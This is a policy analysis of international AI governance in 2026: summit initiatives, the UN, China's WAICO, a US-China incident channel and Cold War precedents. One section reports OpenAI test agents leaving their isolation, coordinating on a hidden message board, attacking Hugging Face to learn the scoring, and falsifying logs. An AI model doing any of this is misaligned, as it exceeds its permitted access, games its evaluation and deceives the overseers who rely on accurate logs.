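AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks the call is aimed at the wrong problem. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told the news agency AWP that politicians are losing control of the companies that make AI, not of the technology. He argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, but that the EU and the American government could act now by enforcing European legislation and existing laws against hacking, and by making developers liable for damage. He expects the recklessness would soon end if executives faced prison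 or their companies faced fines in the billions (cash.ch).

Spielkamp is right that governments should not use a future treaty as an excuse to neglect the laws they have. But American and European courts have little power over a laboratory in China, and liability works badly for a disaster that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue. Enforcement also depends on American prosecutors, whose government has shown little willingness to restrain its leading companies. Governments can enforce their laws while negotiating a treaty, and a country with strong laws has more to offer in a negotiation.

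### Paris, Bridgetown and Manchester

Three more initiatives followed within ten weeks. On 9 November President Macron brought together about fifty people, in person and by video. They included leaders from eight countries, among them Canada, Japan and Britain, as well as the American Treasury Secretary and executives from seven AI companies. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Security, which contains promises by both governments and companies.

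According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the developers promised to publish their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models and build in ways to shut them down. The signatories will develop a common testing framework, drawing on the international network of AI safety institutes, and publish non-sensitive results in a shared public database. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

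The signatories agreed to improve early warnings of serious incidents and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation on them. This could become an incident channel, which would be useful in attacks like the one OpenAI's agents made in July. The company that runs an agent may know what is happening before any government does, so a channel that connected only foreign ministries would not carry warnings in the first hours of such an attack.

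Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French government gave no timetable and no penalties for breaking the promises. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. But two weeks later Macron told the Bridgetown summit that accepting the principles should be a condition of access to markets, according to dpa-AFX. By then 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Macron's condition would give companies a reason to sign by penalizing those that stayed out, which the Finnish and Norwegian call does not do. To enforce it, the EU would have to block a popular American product and would probably face American trade retaliation.

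Barbados and the UN hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. The summit was not meant to negotiate a text, but Guterres used it to ask states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described what the framework might contain in an interview with Goldberg (*A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*). States would use common terms and comparable tests and share what they learn from accidents and near misses, but each would still choose its own rules.

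Guterres also proposed a fund to help countries acquire the skills and equipment to use and test AI, with initial pledges of about $3 billion. The hosts named no donors, according to the Berliner Zeitung, which also found no sign of a commitment to the framework from Washington or Beijing. Low-income countries need the help, as they have only six teams that respond to computer security incidents, compared with about 500 in high-income countries. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the next Secretary-General will have to persuade donors.

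Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants governments to make the right to switch off an AI system a condition of buying it. She also thinks an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. Like Macron, Mottley was looking for power that countries without frontier models already have, in this case the power to refuse to buy. Barbados is too small to use that power alone, but AI companies would find it harder to ignore dozens of countries that wrote the same clause into their contracts.

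Britain wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, Russia and India, to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed it on 30 November for the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the technology must serve the public.

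| | Finnish and Norwegian call | Paris Call | Bridgetown framework | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backers by early December 2026 | 32 states and the European Commission | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders | The UN and Barbados, as hosts | Britain |
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluators | Independent experts, under a common framework | Independent tests that countries can compare | Independent checks on developers |
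| Serious incidents | Governments share reports | Early warnings and perhaps a new mechanism | Reports across borders | Developers report quickly |
| New institution | UN members explore one | None beyond the incident mechanism | Independent oversight, form undecided | None proposed |
| Limits on training | None | None | None | None |

The four proposals overlap so much that governments could easily merge them. All four are proposals for common standards, with some incident reporting, and none would stop a company from training a larger model. This makes them much easier to accept than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but it also means that even full success would leave the race between the United States and China largely unchanged.

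The Manchester plan has the best membership, because the states that have the technology already belong to the G20. Burnham has also promised to share with other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. But the G20 also works by consensus, and President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (AP, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

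The other problem is time. Burnham said the world could not wait for the November 2027 summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. By then, officials will be negotiating over systems that do not exist today. Britain's institute plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, which companies could adopt without waiting for a signed agreement.

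### What consensus did to the talks on autonomous weapons

States have already spent years trying to write rules for one use of AI, weapons that select and attack targets without human control. They discuss these under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members. Guterres had wanted them to start negotiating a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In November seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations, and most members supported work towards a treaty.

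The members instead agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. Campaigners blamed Russia, the United States and other military powers for weakening the text, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, complained that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talk.

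The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. If each of the 128 members independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99<sup>128</sup>, or about 28%. If two thirds were enough, the text would almost certainly pass. But governments do not decide independently, and a small country usually gives way when it is the only one objecting. The calculation therefore underestimates the chance of consensus when objections are minor, and overestimates it when a major power has decided to refuse.

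The need for consensus also changes the text long before anyone objects, because negotiators know which governments might block it and remove whatever those governments dislike. Often only a promise to keep talking remains, which requires no concessions from the objectors and gives them two more years to develop the weapons.

Supporters of a treaty can move the talks to a forum that decides by vote. In 2017, 122 states used this approach to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it. Similarly, on a smaller scale, the General Assembly appointed the AI panel by majority vote, which left the United States outside.

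The UN can therefore write rules for frontier AI by consensus or by majority vote. Consensus lets the states that hold the technology weaken the rules until they no longer matter, while a majority can pass strong rules that those states don't have to obey. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Majority voting does work for bodies that don't need states to obey them, such as a scientific panel, and it may also work for some kinds of laboratory.

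### A laboratory run by the UN

The UN has helped to found research centres before. UNESCO, its scientific and cultural agency, sponsored the early meetings that led to CERN. It also sponsored SESAME, a particle accelerator in Jordan that brought Israel, Iran and Pakistan into one organisation. SESAME's first experiments came about twenty years after it was first proposed. The closest recent proposal for AI is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Yoshua Bengio and several European research groups. It would have a group of states pool computers, data and talent, according to the Paris Peace Forum (2025), but would not put the UN in charge.

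The best argument for a UN laboratory is that it would belong to all countries. CERN is mostly European, MacAskill's AGI project would be mostly American, and the network of safety institutes does not include China. People in Nairobi or Beijing would more readily believe scientists who found a popular model unsafe if neither the US government nor the model's competitors had chosen them.

A UN laboratory would also have reason to study problems that richer institutes neglect. Phillips cites cases from the panel's report in which machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, changed "smallpox" to "syphilis" and "antibiotics" to "insecticides". Such errors could kill patients at a clinic that relies on the translation, but an American company loses few customers because of them.

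Whether these advantages are worth the trouble depends on what the laboratory would do. If it tried to build frontier models, money would be the first obstacle. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of an H100 chip at about $31,000. At that price, the $3 billion that Guterres wants for his fund would buy about 96,000 chips, roughly a tenth of what Reddel and Pataki wanted for a European institute, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. The UN's regular budget is about $3.5 billion a year. The United States is supposed to pay 22% of that and fell far behind on its payments in 2025.

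The General Assembly could create a research centre without facing a Security Council veto, but the United States could still obstruct the centre by withholding money, refusing export licences for American chips and leaving its companies free to ignore requests for help. China could withhold money and scientists. A laboratory building its own frontier models would therefore need at least American consent.

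A laboratory would also be slow to start. Governments agreed to create the scientific panel in September 2024, and its first report appeared 21 months later, although the panel needed no buildings, chips or secret data. Negotiating the terms and choosing the members took most of that time, and the panel worked quickly once it existed. For a laboratory, governments would have to go through the same negotiations and then argue about its site, its security and which nationalities could see the most dangerous work.

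A laboratory that only tested models would be much more practical. The British institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year, judging by AP's comparison with its American counterpart, so a UN laboratory with the same budget would cost less than 3% of the proposed fund each year. It could also run experiments for the panel, whose mandate covers existing research and provides no means of running them. If two governments disagreed about whether a model was dangerous, the panel could ask the laboratory to test it.

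Limited access to models would still constrain a UN laboratory. Like a neutral institute, it could test downloadable models freely but would need the companies' permission to test the strongest closed ones. Elbalad News reported that Guterres has invited experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to contribute to the panel's work, but the invitation gives the UN no right of access. The Paris Call may be more useful, because it includes a promise by developers to give qualified independent experts access. Governments that signed it could press the developers to count a UN laboratory among those experts.

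Some tests, such as those of how well a model can help make a biological weapon, would still be unsuitable for a laboratory open to every nationality. The laboratory would do better to leave them to national institutes and concentrate on languages, reliability and the causes of accidents.

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Wyckoff (2025) favours expanding the existing network of institutions over concentrating AI governance in one place, arguing that only a network can keep up with the technology. This is a good reason not to give a UN laboratory a monopoly on testing, but a weaker reason not to build one, since a network of national institutes leaves out most of the countries that can't afford their own. The UN already supports 27 training centres in five regions, according to WAM (2026). It could begin by paying a few of them to run the same tests on the same downloadable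 models and publish the results, which would not require a treaty or the companies' permission.

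## China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the US-China dialogue

Neither the United States nor China has joined the Finnish and Norwegian call for a stronger international body. China has founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), without the United States. The two governments have also agreed to talk regularly about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents.

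### An organisation based in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Caixin Global (2026) names Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders. No G7 member signed.

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep the development of AI beneficial, safe and fair. The announcement does not mention inspectors, a shared laboratory, voting rules, a budget or conditions for the agreement to take effect. As described, WAICO is a forum that might one day write common standards, but it would give members no way to check what companies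 in other member countries are doing.

China has so far offered practical help. At the conference where WAICO began, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. He also promised centres for applying AI, run jointly with regional groups such as the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training offer is modest, since 1,000 places a year would be about 35 for each founding member even if no other country got any. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, which would be more expensive.

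WAICO has little to withhold from countries that stay out, because governments can already download most Chinese models without joining. Access through WAICO would become more valuable if Chinese companies stopped publishing their models. Chips would be a stronger incentive, but China doesn't have enough advanced chips to meet its own needs.

WAICO's members have not had to choose a side, although the organisation resembles the Soviet bloc's satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in being a rival power's answer to an American-led system. Kazakhstan, whose president offered to host WAICO's Central Asian office, also supports the Finnish and Norwegian call. China put WAICO outside the UN system but described the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI, and Guterres attended the signing. China can sensibly want both, because the UN gives its position legitimacy and hosting an organisation in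 Shanghai gives it influence over staff and agenda.

WAICO changes almost nothing about the race between the two leading countries, because the United States is not a member. Xi promised better Chinese laws and standards to keep AI controllable, but other members have no evident means of enforcing that promise.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but did not meet again in that format. Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the round as part of that month's trade consultations.

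Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published a list of results. The two lists nearly match on AI. Both record a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and an agreement to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" according to the White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and in November according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Neither list contains a limit on AI, a requirement to test models or a penalty for failing to report an incident.

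The two governments differ over what to call the technology. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's list uses "AI" throughout, and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. This is harmless for now, but it could confuse a later negotiation because researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond today's, while an "SI incident" in the American text could involve an ordinary AI agent.

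The channel had made little visible progress when Trump and Xi met again, for an hour, in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to explore a way to give notice of incidents, though it was still unclear what this would cover or how it would work. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that officials had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. It remains unclear whether the round took place that day and what the two sides decided.

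The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding on military AI, which Bessent announced on television the next day. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen points out that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

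Compliance with Trump and Xi's agreement would be very hard to check. Nobody outside an army can see whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or approved it almost immediately, and the leaders have not said which actions count as "major". Both armed forces also have reasons to automate. At the end of September, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*).

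### Why the attack on Hugging Face mattered

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay isolated, but an August investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of them had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, and their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. According to VOA, they also falsified logs to hide what they were doing. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal.

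The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote about the OpenAI hacks that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Hugging Face and OpenAI could resolve their incident between themselves and the American authorities. Had the agents involved entered a Chinese hospital's network instead, investigators in Beijing would have found hundreds of coordinated intruders working from American computers and covering their tracks, which is also what they would expect an attack by the American government to look like.

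In September, Bessent likewise presented the emergency line as a way to deal with major risks such as agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

The July attack also exposed a difficulty with the idea, since a government can't pass on a warning until a company has given it one. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. A 2025 California law gave developers 15 days to report most critical incidents and 24 hours when lives were in imminent danger. Even 24 hours is far too long for a message meant to prevent retaliation.

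### Which incidents, and who answers

Triolo thinks the likely trigger for a notice is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the July attack had hit a Chinese company, it would clearly have called for a notice under Triolo's interpretation, but might well not have under Chan's.

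A low threshold would produce many notices, most of them about trivial break-ins, and each would reveal something about an American or Chinese company's security to the rival country. With a high threshold, the governments would not use the channel until the damage was done, when an explanation is least believable. Triolo's version seems better for a channel meant mainly to prevent misunderstanding, because an intrusion can alarm a government before it causes any harm.

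Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, sets out a fuller agenda. It proposes that the governments first agree on grades of risk, including what counts as a severe loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens when a country fails to report. Most of this requires a shared vocabulary but no shared technology, so it is a realistic place to start. Agreeing on the consequences of not reporting would be the hardest part, because neither government has offered to accept a penalty.

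The AI line also depends on someone answering it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined the call. The two militaries now plan a memorandum on crisis communication, which Xinhua lists separately from the AI channel. Triolo suggests that technical staff at existing AI safety institutes or new regulators could run the AI line. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, thinks that an incident touching nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. These suggestions are compatible, since engineers could exchange network addresses at any hour and the rare case that looked like war would go to the presidents.

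For now, though, the officials who negotiate tariffs also run the dialogue. This has helped the dialogue because those officials meet often, but it also exposes it to trade disputes, and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US government restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. The meeting went ahead anyway, which is mildly encouraging.

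### What a warning can prove

An attacker might also send a message saying that an intrusion was an accident, so the message's value depends on how much more often honest governments send it than dishonest ones do.

Suppose a government finds foreign AI agents in its power grid and thinks an attack and an accident equally likely. Assume that a rival whose agents had escaped would send a warning 90% of the time, and that an attacker would send a false one 10% of the time. These figures are only for illustration. If a warning arrives, the chance that this is an attack falls from 50% to

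0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 10%.

If attackers sent false warnings 90% of the time, the chance would stay at 50% and the message would be useless. A good warning therefore includes something an attacker would not want to reveal, such as the agents' logs, the addresses they are working from or a way to shut them down. Companies would not want to reveal some of this either, because logs can show what a model can do. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects such information.

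Silence carries information too. With the same figures, if no warning arrives, the chance of an attack rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%.

Without fast domestic reporting, the channel could make things worse, at least until each side learns how slow the other's reporting is. A government that has come to rely on the channel will read silence as hostility, when the real reason may be that an AI company hasn't yet told its own government.

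### How far each government will go

Trump and Xi described their positions on 24 September, at the start of the state visit. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). He was reluctant to add guardrails that might cost the United States its lead, which he did not want to share with China. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". He wanted their competition to be a race in which each catches up with the other.

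| | Trump administration | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The race | The United States must stay ahead | Competition should stay within bounds |
| New rules | None wanted in September, "moderate" ones in November | AI must stay under human control, with no limits specified |
| Advanced American chips | Tighter restrictions | Looser restrictions |
| Other countries | Talks with China alone | A larger role for the UN and WAICO |

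Xi's position sounds more cautious, but it has required no sacrifice from China. He has not offered to stop any Chinese training run, and because China is behind, it would gain if the United States slowed down. Trump's claim that the two agreed was more accurate than their rhetoric suggests, since neither proposed to restrain his own country's developers.

Trump's tone softened after Shenzhen. Frudd reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both countries wanted moderate safety rules, though not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Trump also said that "whoever wins SI wins", the belief that makes restraint hardest. Bessent argued the same day that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Bessent blamed Chinese models for any AI-based attack, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face were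 American.

Bessent's most concrete proposed addition to the dialogue is an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. He announced it in a speech on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Abiri (2026) similarly wants the governments' next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a system. Comparing testing methods would be fairly easy, but requiring developers in both countries to use them would mean that the Trump administration had to accept regulation at home. Such a requirement would also be the first part of the dialogue to affect what companies may sell.

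Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Chan thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, and that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. These views are compatible, because a government may feel far enough ahead to talk but not far enough ahead to make concessions. Nothing in November clearly refuted McGuire's view, because the military understanding is unwritten and the rest was a promise to keep working.

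For now, that would rule out the draft treaty to halt work toward superintelligence and anything else that needs inspectors. McGuire is describing two governments that have not yet suffered a disaster, which leaves open whether a frightening enough incident would change the limit.

### The hotline of 1963

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone". That hotline was actually a pair of teleprinters linking Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed to set it up in June 1963, after important messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Written messages reduced the risk of mistranslation and gave leaders time to think. Operators tested the line every hour so that it would work when needed. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly urges Washington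 and Beijing to form a habit of talking before an emergency.

The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty* off the Egyptian coast, American aircraft took off towards the ship. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. An AI channel would likewise let one side explain an alarming act before the other had to guess at its purpose.

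But Johnson knew where his aircraft were going and could call them back. A president may know nothing about a company's AI agents, and the company may be unable to stop them. Agents can also break into hundreds of systems before diplomats can find a translator. That is another reason to connect AI companies directly to the channel, along with people who have the authority to disconnect computers.

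The hotline did not slow the arms race. The Soviet nuclear arsenal grew roughly tenfold over the next two decades, and the first limits on missiles came from separate agreements in 1972. An AI channel would also leave the incentives to race in place, since it would provide no way to count chips or penalise cheating. It might still make both governments more afraid of losing control, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues, that fear favours a pause. Each serious notice would be evidence of the danger from a rival with little reason to exaggerate its own failures. Years of notices about harmless break-ins could instead make both governments less afraid.

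## Why states have stayed out, and what brought others in

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful treaty that requires governments to give something up. Every country eventually agreed under it to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The table compares the protocol with the other precedents, the proposals for AI and the arrangements in place by December 2026.

| Case | Are the states that hold the technology in? | Can others see compliance? | What do members gain over outsiders? | What follows a breach? |
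|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (failed) | The US offered, the Soviet Union refused | Any unlicensed mine would be a breach | Leased fuel for power stations | Penalties without a veto |
| CERN, 1954 | Western Europe only | Little to check | Use of its machines | Loss of access |
| Intelsat, 1964 | The US and allies, not the Soviet Union | Little to check | Votes and a share of the business | Little at stake |
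| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | The five recognised powers, which keep their bombs | At declared plants | Civilian nuclear trade | A report to the Security Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Nearly all | No inspectors | Little | A complaint to the Security Council |
| IIASA, 1972 | Both Cold War blocs | Little to check | Contacts and shared models | Members can leave |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | All | Trade records and air samples | Trade, and money for poorer members | Trade limits, with help to comply |
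| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Nearly all | At declared plants | Trade in listed chemicals | Lost votes, or force from outside |
| New START, 2010 (expired) | The US and Russia, not China | Yes, until inspections stopped | A limit on the rival | The other side stops too |
| Neutral AI institute (proposal) | It could start without them | Little to check | Shared tools and computers | Loss of access |
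| MAGIC (proposal) | It would need all of them | Large clusters only | Research results | Loss of chips |
| Intelsat for AGI (proposal) | The US and allies, with China invited | Supervised training runs | Shares, votes and models | Loss of AI trade, subject to a US veto |
| Draft treaty to halt superintelligence | It would need the US and China | Large clusters only | Supervised access to chips | Sanctions, then force |
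| UN scientific panel, 2025 | China supports it, the US voted against its members | Nothing to comply with | Nothing | Nothing |
| Finnish and Norwegian call, 2026 | Neither the US nor China | Undecided | Nothing | Governments would meet |
| WAICO, 2026 | China, not the US | No inspectors announced | Training and regional centres | Nothing announced |
| US-China incident channel, 2026 | Both | Only if someone traces an incident | Warnings from the rival | No penalty |

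Rivals have joined the same arrangement when it required little of them, exempted them, or put them at a serious disadvantage if they stayed out. New START is the main exception. It set real limits on the United States and Russia, and each gained only the other's restraint in return. But it depended on the two having roughly equal nuclear arsenals and on no third country having one of similar size.

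### Keeping a lead, or being frozen behind

The Trump administration says openly that it wants to stay ahead. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the head of the White House science office called the government's AI Action Plan "a strategy for winning the AI race". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express. In the race game, that belief raises the payoff from racing alone. According to the column, a bigger prize for the winner makes an agreement rational in fewer situations in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

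China complains that the United States is trying to hold it back. At a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, its executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, urged countries to reject decoupling and "erecting high fences around a small yard" (United Nations transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). The phrase refers to an American slogan for strictly guarding a few important technologies. Ma also accused unnamed governments of stretching the idea of national security too far.

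The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the September 2026 proposal to slow AI development an attempt to curb China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The charge has some basis. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories are behind because they are short of computing power. If both countries agreed to stop training larger models while those controls remained, China would be agreeing to stay behind.

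### How long the American lead is

Most estimates put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the leading US models. Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it about eight months behind. The center also said the gap was widening, but an independent index cited in The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* showed it holding steady.

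Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best downloadable Chinese models were four to seven months behind the US, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Since then, the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and American developers have made their models harder to copy. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could grow to nine months as a result.

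Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the top American model led by 2.7% in March. That is a lead in test scores. On a test where the best score rises 5% a year, it equals about six and a half months of progress, so estimates of the gap in scores and in time can both be right.

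Public rankings also change quickly. China's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). The rankings may also understate the American lead. The ChinaTalk article adds about two months to its estimate of the lead because American companies often keep their best models private for longer.

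### What a long or a short lead does to the incentive to agree

As the gap between the leading country and its rival narrows, an agreement becomes more necessary but harder to police. A country with a long lead can slow down for a while without a treaty, but one with a short lead needs its rival to slow down too and has less time to catch it cheating. In Gan's example, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if the leader halts, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

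American officials have found reasons to refuse in both situations. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Others in Washington want a longer lead first, but could not tell Qian how long it had to be. More accurate measurements are unlikely to settle this argument. Qian thinks that fear of China matters more than benchmarks, and that much of the evidence behind the fear is weak. For example, of 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, despite worries about such researchers going home.

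Expectations about how the gap will change may matter even more than its current size. If the terms of a deal depend on the gap between the two countries when they sign, a government that expects its position to improve has a reason to wait.

| The US expects its lead to | China expects the American lead to | Who wants to sign now |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink | Shrink | The US |
| Grow | Grow | China |
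| Grow | Shrink | Neither |
| Shrink | Grow | Both |

In 1946 neither side wanted to sign, since many American officials expected a long nuclear monopoly and Stalin expected to catch up. The position in 2026 looks similar, since Trump is confident of the American lead and China believes it can close the gap. Tighter chip controls might eventually convince China that delay would weaken its position, but they would also make the United States more willing to wait.

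### Sovereignty, secrecy and distrust of the sponsor

Kratsios gave the clearest official American refusal at the same Security Council debate in September 2025. He said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to take central control of AI and govern it globally. He argued that progress depended on the independence and sovereignty of nations, and that too much regulation would make it easier to use AI for tyranny.

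The administration has repeated this position since. In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios said that AI governance "must be local" and accused the UN's Global Dialogue of maintaining an atmosphere of fear. He told other governments that putting their people first did not mean joining efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". That rules out almost every international body, since any with enough power to be more than symbolic takes that power from governments. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg again rejected a global framework and offered partnerships among free-market economies instead, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

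Axios (2025) took the September speech as a sign that the United States might stay out of any global agreement on AI disasters. A year later, the United States agreed to an incident channel with China. Its objection is therefore to bodies in which other countries can outvote it, a problem that a bilateral deal avoids.

A closely related reason is distrust of whoever runs an institution. *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (Global Times, 2026) reports that when the United States voted against the UN panel's members, its representatives said they would work with "like-minded nations". The article concludes that Washington wants small groups it can dominate. The Global Times is a hostile source, but the history of Intelsat supports its conclusion, because the United States kept those negotiations out of the UN for much the same reason. The distrust is mutual, as no G7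 government joined China's organisation in Shanghai.

Nobody has formally asked either government to admit AI inspectors yet, but if someone did, the government would probably cite secrecy at once as a reason to refuse. The United States rejected the biological weapons protocol of 2001 partly to protect defence research and company secrets, and UN members kept military AI out of the mandates of both the panel and the dialogue. Any agency with inspectors would face the trade-off between transparency and security.

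### Exports, and countries that fear being shut out

American AI companies give their government a lot of influence abroad. Kratsios said that four of them planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and that more than three quarters of the billion people using leading American AI platforms live in other countries. He announced loans and volunteers to help poorer countries adopt American products. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* cites an executive order whose stated aim is for the world to adopt American technology, standards and governance models. The administration therefore doesn't object to common standards if they are American. American companies could lose sales if a UN body wrote different standards.

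Many developing countries want a UN role but fear rules that would deny them the technology. In the Security Council debate, Algeria's foreign minister said Africa had 18% of the world's people and 1% of its capacity to store and process data. He did not want it to miss the AI revolution as it had missed the industrial one. Pakistan's defence minister said AI must not become a tool of "coercion or technological monopoly". Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked the UN to stop a few countries and companies from concentrating AI in ways that excluded the rest.

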